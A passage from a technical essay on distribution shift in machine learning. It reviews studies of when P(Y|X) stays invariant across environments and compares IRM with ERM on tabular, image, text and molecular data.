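Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five tabular datasets. Three contain US census survey data on income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations from 22 algorithms. To split the drops in accuracy, they used the best model from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

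The table lists their seven selected settings. R² measures how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy across all the models, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
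| Changed address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income over $50,000 | younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The last row is mainly a check on the method. Liu and colleagues created this shift by sampling different proportions of people under and over 25 from the same data. Because age is one of the features, changing these proportions cannot change P(Y|X), so the correct value was zero.

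Liu and colleagues' main result is that P(Y|X) was mainly responsible in 80% of 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Elsewhere in the paper, P(Y|X) accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%, and neither share matches the 80%. The number 169 also equals the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, one of which has a drop of only 6.4 points in the table. The percentages may therefore describe all the pairs and not only those with large drops. Either way, P(Y|X) accounts for most of the drop in a large majority of pairs. Liu and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and extended it to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods.

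Nearly all these pairs compare places, and full invariance fit better within a single place. Liu and colleagues also took five tabular benchmarks often used to compare demographic groups. For each benchmark, they trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. The model did almost as well as the best model trained on the smallest group itself, which suggests that P(Y|X) is similar in both groups.

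### Which assumption do these results refute?

If a large part of a shift is due to changes in P(Y|X), full invariance fails for the recorded features, but partial invariance may still hold because it concerns only P(Y|X_c). For example, graphs (a) and (c) satisfy partial invariance even though P(Y|X) changes in both.

We can see this by applying the same method to Colored MNIST. A classifier that uses only colour is the best choice in the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time. Its error rises from 10% there to 90% in the test environment. On the shared mix, half of the pictures of each shape are red, and the classifier's error is 14% with the first environment's labels and 86% with the test environment's. The change in P(Y|X) therefore accounts for about 71 of the 80 points of added error, or 89%. This is the same share as for income in California and Puerto Rico, yet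 in Colored MNIST the label's distribution given the shape never changes.

Liu and colleagues did not test partial invariance, which would require choosing the causal features and repeating the comparison with those alone. There is some reason to expect that it would fail too. Reddy and colleagues judge that in 11 of 16 common tabular prediction tasks, the features are causes of the label, not effects. If every recorded feature is a cause, X_c is the whole input and the two assumptions are the same, so a change in P(Y|X) refutes both. But these judgements are rough, and a survey answer such as marital status can easily be both a cause and an effect of income.

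Liu and colleagues also looked for what was missing in Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place, using the shared mix of inputs, and looked for people for whom the two models gave different predictions. Many were college-educated people working in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. The drop in accuracy then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

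This is consistent with an unmeasured cause whose distribution changes, but it does not prove that language explains the difference in pay. Californians with poor English may earn less partly because many are recent immigrants, and Puerto Ricans may earn less because of the local economy. A model that learned the California pattern would do better in Puerto Rico even if language had little effect on pay there. The new feature also gave no significant improvement in South Dakota, where accuracy had dropped by 9.9 points, so whatever was missing there was something else.

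### Hidden confounding as a general explanation

Reddy and colleagues propose that most of these failures have the same cause. Their model is a version of graph (e) in which the hidden variable U affects the features as well as the label, and the environment changes the distribution of U. P(Y | X, U) is the same in every environment, but nobody observes U.

Such a variable can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Suppose U is 0, 5 and 10 in three environments, and

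X = U + small noise
Y = X − 2U + small noise

Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the averages of X and Y are (0, 0) in the first environment, (5, −5) in the second, and (10, −10) in the third, so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. This is called Simpson's paradox. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that linear regression learned the wrong direction, and that IRM and two other methods designed for new environments behaved similarly.

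Their remedy is to give the model some information about the environment, such as the average of X there. In the example, this average equals U, so the model can learn the correct formula, Y = X − 2 × (average of X). The method requires a batch of inputs from the new environment but no labels. It would fail if a new environment also changed X directly, because the average would then no longer equal U.

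The example also shows why ERM can be hard to beat. In a fourth environment with U = 15, X averages 15 and Y averages −15. The downward line through the pooled data predicts the average Y correctly. A line with the correct upward slope, fitted to the first three environments, predicts 5 and is off by 20.

Their main theoretical result is less convincing. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ be the features a model extracts and Ŷ its prediction. For features that are all causes of the label, or all effects of it, Reddy and colleagues state that

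I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within environments, and the second is the information the prediction leaves unused. They conclude that a good model must learn relationships specific to each environment.

When the features are causes, the proof rests on two inequalities:

I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E)
I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ)

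They argue that conditioning on the label opens a path between the features and the environment, while conditioning on the features partly blocks the path between the label and the environment. However, the following identity holds for any three variables:

I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)

The inequalities imply that the left side is at most zero and the right side is at least zero, so both must be zero. The result therefore covers only cases where the effects happen to cancel.

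It fails in simple cases. Suppose U is 0 in one environment and 1 in another, and a feature and the label each copy U with a 10% error rate. Within each environment, the feature carries no information about the label, so the formula implies that the prediction carries none either. But if we pool equal amounts of data from both environments, the feature matches the label 82% of the time. Adding a weak effect of the feature on the label, as the model requires, barely changes these numbers. The advice to learn environment-specific relationships may still be good, but it needs support from experiments.

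Reddy and colleagues also argue that proxies for U (recorded variables that U affects) make P(Y|X) more stable. In their simulations, adding proxies reduced prediction error and the shift in P(Y|X). This benefit depends on the environment acting only through U. In the "confounded" variant of Colored MNIST, colour is a proxy for the hidden flip of the label, but the environment also changes how reliable the colour is. As a result, adding colour to shape creates a shift in P(Y|X) that is absent with shape alone.

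### Is there hidden confounding in real data?

For real data, Reddy and colleagues used eight of the 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers areas such as health, education and public policy. They estimated how much P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) change between environments and found that all four change significantly in every dataset. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding.

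Seven of the eight estimates for P(Y|X) are impossible. They lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information, so I(Y; E | X) cannot exceed 1. Only the estimate for ASSISTments, an education dataset, is possible, at 0.37. Testing whether the estimates differ from zero does not help, because an estimator with errors this large could also give a positive value when P(Y|X) has not changed.

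Even if the estimates were correct, changes in all four distributions would not show that there is a hidden variable or that partial invariance fails. Adding an arrow from E to X_c in graph (a) also changes all four, although that graph has no hidden variable and partial invariance holds. The other evidence for particular confounders is weak because it consists of suggestions that Reddy and colleagues requested from the language model GPT-4o.

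The accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives averages over the datasets in the comparison. VREx penalizes differences in error between environments, and group DRO minimizes the error of the worst group.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ERM) | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (ERM) | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
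| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

If partial invariance held and the spurious features changed a lot, we would expect IRM to lose accuracy in training environments and gain it in new ones. Here it lost accuracy in both. Either there was no useful invariant relationship to find or IRM was badly tuned, and both could be true. The figures are averages over five random choices of settings, and IRM is sensitive to the strength of its penalty. Liu and colleagues tuned each method over 200 configurations and also found no consistent gain from methods meant to be robust, but they did not include IRM.

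### Invariance among similar environments

Choraria and colleagues take a less drastic approach, requiring invariance only within a group of environments similar to the one where the model will be used, so that IRM does not discard a cause just because its effect differs elsewhere. For example, a feature's effect may drift slowly over a century but stay nearly constant over four decades.

Choraria and colleagues' method has two versions. "Partitioning" trains only on the similar environments. "Conditioning" uses data from all environments to reduce the average error but applies the IRM constraint only to the similar ones, which helps when data is scarce. Both versions require knowing which environments are similar. Because the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of environments, the method relies on known facts, such as dates, to group them.

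In one experiment, the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010 were predicted from data on houses built earlier. Prices were rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Method | Construction years in training | Mean squared error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM, partitioning | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
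| IRM, conditioning | 1910–1970 for error, 1930–1970 for invariance | 0.490 | 1.035 |

IRM did worse than ERM when it had to find relationships that held across all six decades, as we would expect if the determinants of house prices changed. Most of the later improvement came from dropping the oldest houses, which also helped ERM. On the same four decades, IRM was hardly better than ERM on average, but its error in the worst decade was about 9% lower.

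The task in a second experiment was to classify technical terms in computer science papers from 2010 to 2016. Accuracy was 80.0% with ERM, 79.5% with ordinary IRM, and 81.2% with the best version of the new method. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was one or two points for some methods.

The method applies partial invariance only within a neighbourhood of environments, and gives no guarantee for environments outside it. Choraria and colleagues also concede that ERM would probably beat both kinds of IRM when all the features are causes. Enforcing invariance is therefore worthwhile only when there are also spurious features to remove.

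### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known pattern that seems to contradict this pessimism. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. On suitably rescaled axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Models that did better on familiar data reliably did better on shifted data, although their accuracy there was usually lower.

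If models gained accuracy by using correlations that reverse in other distributions, the line should slope downwards. Some researchers have therefore taken its upward slope as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. For animal pictures from new camera traps, R² was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch. For tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new one.

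In the tabular data of Liu and colleagues, the relationship is much weaker in the five settings where P(Y|X) causes most of the drop (R² of at most 0.511) than in the other two (at least 0.749). But R² does not fall steadily as the share of the drop due to P(Y|X) rises. The taxi data has the largest share, 100%, and a higher R² than the accident data, where the share is 60%. With seven settings, the evidence supports little more than this rough contrast.

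A weak relationship also doesn't prove that P(Y|X) has changed. In the tumour data, Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging. If pathologists at every hospital would label the same image the same way, full invariance holds, but models may still perform very differently on stains they have never seen. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the relationship negative.

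A strong relationship between training and test accuracy does not prove that P(Y|X) has stayed the same either. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in the test environment instead of 10%, the colour classifier would be more accurate in both environments, even though P(Y|X) would have changed and colour would still be spurious in the sense used here. The shape classifier would be more accurate in the test environment only if the match rate fell below 75%.

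*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the requirement is roughly that the spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

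This is a good objection to using such benchmarks to compare IRM with ERM. If the shortcut still helps in the test environment, a method that removes it will score lower than ERM, even if it removes the shortcut completely. But the benchmarks are still evidence about real shifts. New satellite images and new camera traps are real shifts, and models that use every available correlation often do well on them. Other real shifts may be less mild, since the benchmarks include only those that researchers chose to collect.

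Averages can also hide failures within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the shifted data of common benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse, and found some that contained more than half of the shifted data. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*. A search for reversals will tend to find some by chance, so the results are most persuasive when a subset has a recognizable meaning, as these patient groups do.

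### Images and text

Little evidence on images and text is comparable to the tabular results. Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less in images and text, because pixels and words usually contain most of the information that determines the label, unless the labels are very noisy. This is a conjecture, since all their data concerns economics and transport. *Domain Generalization* (2025) also classes the shift in standard image benchmarks, such as from photographs to drawings, as covariate shift, but this describes the set-up and is not a measured result. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* contrasts datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, whose spurious signals shift strongly, with benchmarks whose shifts are subtle and involve many features at once. Researchers built the first kind to contain a shortcut, as Grunenwald and colleagues did by planting cues in text,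 so we cannot use these datasets to estimate how often such shortcuts occur.

The method of Cai and colleagues is also hard to apply to raw images because it needs inputs that could have come from either environment. A model can often recognize a hospital from its stains or a camera from its background, so almost no images would receive much weight in the shared mix. Researchers could instead compare summaries of the images, such as a neural network's internal features, and Liu and colleagues suggest studying data of this kind. But if a summary leaves out something that affects the label, P(Y | summary) could differ between environments even if P(Y | image) did not, for the same reason that pay seems to change when a dataset leaves out language.

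## How the labels were made, and which shifts fit which assumption

The case for full invariance starts from data that a person labelled after looking at each input. In much of the case for partial invariance, the label exists first and causes the input, as when a disease makes people cough. Both kinds of data are common, and people who favour different assumptions often have different kinds in mind.

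*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prediction in the causal direction, where the input affects the label, from anti-causal prediction, where the label affects the input. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text affects the votes, and predicting votes from the text is causal prediction. Predicting the star rating from the same text is anti-causal, because reviewers usually know how many stars they will give before they write, and they write the text to explain the rating.

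When the label comes first, the stable process is usually the one that turns labels into features. P(X_c|Y) then stays fixed, whereas partial invariance is about P(Y|X_c). For two labels, Bayes' rule connects them:

P(Y = 1 | x_c) / P(Y = 0 | x_c) = [P(x_c | Y = 1) / P(x_c | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

The first factor on the right is the same in every environment. The second is the ratio of the label frequencies, which can change between environments. So if X_c does not fully determine the label, partial invariance requires the label frequencies to be the same in every environment. Graph (a) does not require this, because X_c is a cause of the label there.

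### Reviews

On a website with many one-star reviews, the word "perfect" is weaker evidence of a five-star rating, just as a cough was weaker evidence of infection in the winter with few cases. Partial invariance is plausible for star ratings only between products or websites with a similar mix of ratings.

Full invariance can fail even when the mix is the same. Veitch and colleagues describe a model whose predicted film rating changes when "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh Grant" in the review. Such names can predict ratings if, say, fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than fans of horror. How well the names predict ratings then depends on who writes reviews for the website.

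Helpful votes may break both the partial and full invariance assumptions. Readers vote after seeing the text, which would fit full invariance, but they are not a fixed panel of annotators. Veitch and colleagues suggest that book buyers may be readier than other customers to mark reviews as helpful. If so, "Great value, arrived quickly" would get more votes under a book than under a pair of shoes. The type of product would then affect the label directly, which is the arrow E → Y.

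### Photographs labelled by annotators

When annotators label from the photograph alone, the graph is E → X → Y and full invariance holds. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions digits so blurry that people may use the background colour to label them. This is graph (d), which breaks only partial invariance. Full invariance fails if the annotator's guess also depends on where they think the picture comes from. For example, an annotator in a dairy region may call a brown blur in a field a cow, while one in a region with many stables may call it a horse.

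Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, instead describe many benchmark tasks as anti-causal. Whether this fits photographs depends on whether Y means the animal, which was in front of the camera before anyone labeled the picture, or the annotator's answer. For a clear picture, the two agree and X_c leaves no doubt about the label, so both assumptions hold. The choice matters when a picture is unclear, such as a dark shape at night that could be a deer or a cow. If annotators everywhere call this shape a deer 60% of the time, P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. If the labels came from GPS collars instead, the share of such shapes labeled deer would depend on how many deer and cows live near each camera.

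Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shows that the graph alone does not determine whether P(Y|X) changes. The backgrounds were chosen to match the type of bird 95% of the time, so the label affects the spurious feature, as in graph (a). But a clearly visible bird determines the label, so P(Y|X) hardly changes when the backgrounds do. Errors on this dataset therefore reflect training more than a broken invariance.

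Qin and colleagues try to infer the causal graph from a model's errors. A network trained with ERM on digits whose colours match their labels 90% of the time does badly when the colours are random. They take this as evidence against a hidden common cause of colour and label, arguing that such a cause would not confound the relation between digit and label. The inference fails because a hidden common cause can also make colour predictive in the training data, and ERM uses any predictive feature, so the network would do badly with or without a common cause.

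### Diagnoses recorded apart from the scan

In medical data, the label often comes from a laboratory test or a later examination rather than from the scan. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 20% of patients who get a chest scan have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 scanned patients at either hospital, 160 have pneumonia and a shadow, and another 160 have a shadow without pneumonia. A patient with a shadow therefore has a 50% chance of having pneumonia at both hospitals, so partial invariance holds.

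Now suppose portable scanners leave a mark on the picture. The first hospital uses them for patients too ill to stand, who make up 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If the mark and the shadow are independent given the disease, 96 patients with pneumonia and 16 without it have both, so the probability of pneumonia given both is 86%. The second hospital uses portable scanners for a random 30% of its patients, so the probability there stays at 50%. Full invariance fails because the probability of pneumonia given the same picture differs between the two hospitals.

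Marks of this kind are a standard example of a shortcut. Chen and colleagues mention hospital tokens on lung scans, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) mentions device markers that a pneumonia model might rely on. But if the mark identifies the hospital, and predicts pneumonia because some hospitals have more cases, partial invariance fails too. At a hospital where 5% of patients have pneumonia, only 17% of patients with a shadow have it. Weighting the patients so that every hospital has the same share of pneumonia cases restores partial invariance and also removes the correlation between such a mark and the disease.

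Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease distributions may all change at once. A new protocol that affects only X_s leaves partial invariance intact. A change in disease prevalence breaks both assumptions unless the scan leaves no doubt about the diagnosis. A change in the diagnostic criteria breaks both even when the scan leaves no doubt.

The same scan can also support full invariance if the label was made differently. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that health workers at 11 clinics in Thailand used to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. Lighting could become a shortcut if staff more often left the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Wang and Veitch treat the task as anti-causal because the disease affects the photograph. If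 specialists had instead produced the labels by grading these same photographs, the labels would come from the input, and full invariance would be the natural assumption.

### Sentences written to fit a label

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the dataset MNLI, crowd workers received a first sentence and a label, and then wrote a second sentence to fit. The label therefore came before part of the input. Workers who were asked to write a contradiction often used a negation word such as "not", so these words predict the label "contradiction". Researchers call such traces of the writing process annotation artefacts.

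X_c is the meaning of the two sentences and X_s is the negation word. The graph is therefore X_c ← Y → X_s ← E, where E might be the group of writers or their instructions. Partial invariance requires stable label frequencies, which researchers can arrange by requesting the same number of sentences for each label.

Whether full invariance also holds depends on how clearly the sentences determine the label. If the first sentence is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the second is "The man is awake", any reader can see the contradiction, and the choice of words adds no evidence about the label. But if the sentences are "A woman is walking her dog" and "The woman is not at work", the worker could have written the second to contradict the first or to be merely compatible with it. If workers use "not" mainly for contradictions, the word is evidence of which label the worker received. The word would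 not be evidence of the label if other people had labelled existing pairs of sentences after reading them.

Models trained on MNLI also tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set was built to remove this correlation. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a language model trained with ERM was right 84.1% of the time on data like MNLI and 64.9% on HANS. This drop is consistent with full invariance, because a model can fail on HANS without any change in P(Y|X). For example, "The lawyer called the judge" clearly does not entail "The judge called the lawyer", although the words are the same, and a model that gets such pairs wrong has failed to learn P(Y|X).

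### Molecules

Chemists represent a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds. Work on predicting molecular properties often assumes that a small part of this network, such as a functional group, determines the property, while the rest varies with the environment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, model two ways for the rest to become correlated with the property. Leaving out noise, they are:

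| | Label | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (FIIF) | Y = f(X_c) | X_s = g(X_c, E) |
| Informative (PIIF) | Y = f(X_c) | X_s = g(Y, E) |

Graph (b), the redundant case, satisfies both assumptions. Graph (a), the informative case, satisfies only partial invariance if the label is noisy. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a third case, in which the environment alone determines the spurious part. This case also satisfies both assumptions.

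The informative case is hard to take literally for molecules. A laboratory measures a property after the molecule exists, so the result cannot affect the molecule's structure. But chemists could still create the correlation by finding an active compound and making many variants with the same backbone. The backbone may then become evidence of activity beyond what the known functional group provides.

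Both mechanisms can occur in one dataset. In an artificial task by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the model has to recognize whether a network contains a "house" or a "cycle". Networks with a house usually also contain a hexagon and usually have green nodes. The hexagon and the colour could each be redundant or informative. According to their comparison of methods, the guarantees for IRM cover only the informative case, while several methods designed for networks cover only the redundant one.

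All of these models exclude an arrow from X_s to Y. If a functional group behaves differently on different backbones, the backbone affects the property, and partial invariance fails, as in graph (d). Full invariance may still hold, since the whole molecule is the input. But if laboratories use different assays or thresholds for "active", the graph has an arrow E → Y and both assumptions fail. Gui and colleagues' method also requires the causal substructure to be independent of the environment. If one laboratory tests unusually many molecules with that substructure, this requirement fails, but neither invariance assumption is violated.

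### Selection by label and spurious feature

Sometimes environments differ only in which examples somebody kept. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts quality in this sample even if it does not among all films.

To see what such selection does, suppose every environment draws from the same population, in which X_s is independent of X_c given Y. Environment e keeps an example with probability s_e(y, x_s), which depends on its label and spurious feature. The probability of keeping an example with label y and causal features x_c is then

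k_e(y) = Σ P(x_s | y) · s_e(y, x_s), summed over all values x_s

It does not depend on x_c, because X_c carries no further information about X_s once the label is known. Applying Bayes' rule to the examples that remain gives

P(Y = 1 | x_c, kept) / P(Y = 0 | x_c, kept) = [P(Y = 1 | x_c) / P(Y = 0 | x_c)] × [k_e(1) / k_e(0)]

The overall label frequencies change by the same factor:

P(Y = 1 | kept) / P(Y = 0 | kept) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [k_e(1) / k_e(0)]

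So P(Y|X_c) keeps its original value only if k_e(1) = k_e(0), meaning that selection leaves the label frequencies unchanged. The one exception is when X_c determines the label, because the ratio on the right is then zero or infinite and no factor can change it. Two selected environments can also have the same P(Y|X_c) as each other if selection changes the label frequencies in the same way in both.

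For example, suppose 800 reviews contain the same words of praise, 600 of them for good films and 200 for bad ones. In each group, half of the reviews are of horror films and half are of comedies. Suppose also that good and bad films are equally common overall. One website keeps every review of a good horror film and half of all other reviews. Another keeps every review of a good horror film or a bad comedy, and half of the rest.

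| | No selection | Keeps all good horror | Keeps all good horror and bad comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good films, among all reviews | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Good films, given the praise | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| Good films, given the praise and horror | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Good films, given the praise and comedy | 75% | 75% | 60% |

Full invariance fails on both websites, but partial invariance fails only on the one that changes the overall share of good films.

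The same condition matters for methods that use the spurious feature and the label to split one dataset into artificial environments. Chen and colleagues prove that if label proportions differ between these environments, a predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint across them cannot be independent of the spurious features given the label. When an earlier method split MNLI this way, they found that the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in the first environment and 0.17 in the second. They correct such differences by weighting the examples. When they deliberately halved the estimated share of one label in these weights, test accuracy on digits with two spurious features fell from 70.2% to 59.4%.

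Selecting examples by the input alone preserves full invariance. If a hospital keeps only scans with a certain mark, regardless of diagnosis, P(Y|X) does not change for the scans it keeps.

### Causal, confounded and selected shifts

Many training methods try to find X_c by forcing the model's features to be independent of some spurious attribute A, such as colour or background. The difficulty is that X_c itself satisfies different independences in different graphs. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort shifts by how A is related to the label:

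| Shift | Relation between label and attribute | Independence that X_c satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | X_c ⊥ A, and also X_c ⊥ A given Y |
| Causal | Y → A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
| Confounded | Y ← U → A, U hidden | X_c ⊥ A |
| Selected | selection depends on Y and A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |

In a causal shift, the path X_c → Y → A is a chain, so we have to condition on the label to close it. In a confounded shift, the path is X_c → Y ← U → A, and conditioning on the label opens it because the label is a collider. A penalty that compares only examples with the same label is therefore right for causal shifts but wrong for confounded ones. If the distribution of X_c differs between environments, we must also make all these comparisons within each environment.

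Kaur and colleagues use this conflict to prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every type of shift, even with only one spurious attribute. Any method that always imposes the same constraint will therefore fail on some dataset, which helps explain why methods that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another.

Kaur and colleagues assume partial invariance, which follows from their graphs for independent, causal and confounded shifts, where the environment affects only the attribute. Selected shifts need an extra condition. Kaur and colleagues say that either X_c must determine the label or the noise in the label must be unrelated to what drives the selection. The derivation above adds a third possibility, a selection that leaves the label frequencies unchanged. Partial invariance can also fail for confounded shifts if the environment changes the hidden variable U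 itself, as in graph (e). This happens in their artificial data for the confounded case, where the label follows the rule based on X_c 77.5% of the time in training and always in the test, so P(Y|X_c) changes.

Kaur and colleagues classify several real datasets using what is known about how the data were collected. They class the negation words in MNLI and the backgrounds in Waterbirds as causal shifts, hospital as an independent attribute for tumour detection, and mentions of demographic groups as a confounded attribute for toxic comments. Such classifications can be debatable. For example, among patients scanned for COVID-19, those lying down were more likely to be ill, and Kaur and colleagues class this correlation as confounded. But illness makes people lie down, which would make the shift causal and call for the opposite constraint.

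Their experiments show how much the constraint can matter. On photographs of toys whose lighting matched the category in training but not in the test, accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5% |
| Features independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Features independent of lighting, given the environment | 76.2% |
| Features independent of lighting, given the label | 79.7% |
| Features independent of lighting, given the label and environment | 85.4% |

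The shift is causal and the environments contain different toys, so the last constraint is the right one. The comparison with ERM favors the constrained methods, because they also received the lighting of each training picture. All four constrained methods used that information, so the differences among them are better evidence than the comparison with ERM.

Veitch and colleagues had found the same pattern in text. They used Amazon clothing reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, and set how strongly it correlated with the label. When the label was helpful votes, the best penalty made predictions independent of sentiment across all examples. When the label was the product's category, which affects the text, the best penalty made them independent only among examples with the same label. The penalty across all examples made the category model more sensitive to changes in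 sentiment. On MNLI, the penalty within labels greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the penalty across all examples did not improve it.

### Which graphs have an invariant part

Wang and Veitch ask more generally when the input contains a part with a stable role. They consider shifts in which a hidden variable U links the label to a spurious factor, such as room lighting, and environments differ only in the distribution of U. The invariant part of the input is everything that the spurious factor does not affect. They prove that only three families of graphs fit this set-up, and that something different stays fixed in each.

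| Family | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | disease and retinal photograph | P(X_c given Y) |
| Confounded outcome | review text and helpful votes | P(X_c) |
| Confounded descendant | disease and tests for its causes and effects | P(Y given X_c) |

Only the confounded-descendant family guarantees partial invariance, and in that family X_c consists of the direct causes of the label. Finding an invariant part of the input therefore does not guarantee a stable prediction.

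The confounded-outcome family offers the least, because a change in the audience can alter how readers respond to the same text. There may therefore be no predictor that works well for every product. Veitch and colleagues noted one exception. If the audience only adds a fixed amount to everyone's score, the effect of the text stays the same.

In the anti-causal family, the only obstacle is a change in the label frequencies. Suppose a retinal model misses 30% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of patients have the disease, its error rate is 7.5%. At a clinic where 20% have it, the rate rises to 10%, although the model is no worse at recognizing either group. Wang and Veitch show that the average loss can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequencies. They think large changes are uncommon in practice, which may be true of many photographs but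 is a risky assumption for diseases.

They also propose a version of IRM that weights the examples in each environment so that all environments have the same label frequencies. Researchers who use IRM often already balance the labels without reporting it. Wang and Veitch point out that balancing the labels replaces the assumption that P(Y|X_c) is fixed with the assumption that P(X_c|Y) is fixed.

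The following table lists the most plausible assumption for each kind of shift, including the tabular records of people from the previous section.

| Shift | Plausible assumption | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from new places, labelled from the picture | full | annotators use local knowledge or different rules |
| Scans from a new hospital, diagnosis recorded separately | partial, if the disease is equally common | the disease becomes more or less common |
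| Sentence pairs by new writers, written to fit a label | partial; also full if the meaning is clear | the mix of labels changes |
| Review text and star ratings, new product or website | partial, if the mix of ratings is similar | one product gets many more bad reviews |
| Review text and helpful votes, new audience | full, if readers judge alike | some audiences vote more generously |
| New molecules, property fixed by a substructure | partial; also full if the rest is redundant | the rest of the molecule matters, or assays differ |
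| Selection by label and spurious feature | partial, if label frequencies stay the same | the selection favours one label |
| Selection by the input alone | full | an unrecorded cause of the label also affects selection |
| Tabular records of people, new place or year | often neither | unrecorded causes or label definitions change |

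## Whether a model should drop the spurious features

Whether a model should drop the spurious features, X_s, also depends on which assumption holds. If X_s is redundant, the model can drop it without losing predictive information. Under partial invariance without redundancy, dropping X_s makes the model less accurate where the spurious correlation holds, but keeps it from failing where the correlation reverses.

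We can put numbers on both sides of this trade with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the true label. In environment e, the best model that uses only X_c has a higher loss than the best model that uses both kinds of feature. The difference is

I_e(Y; X_s | X_c)

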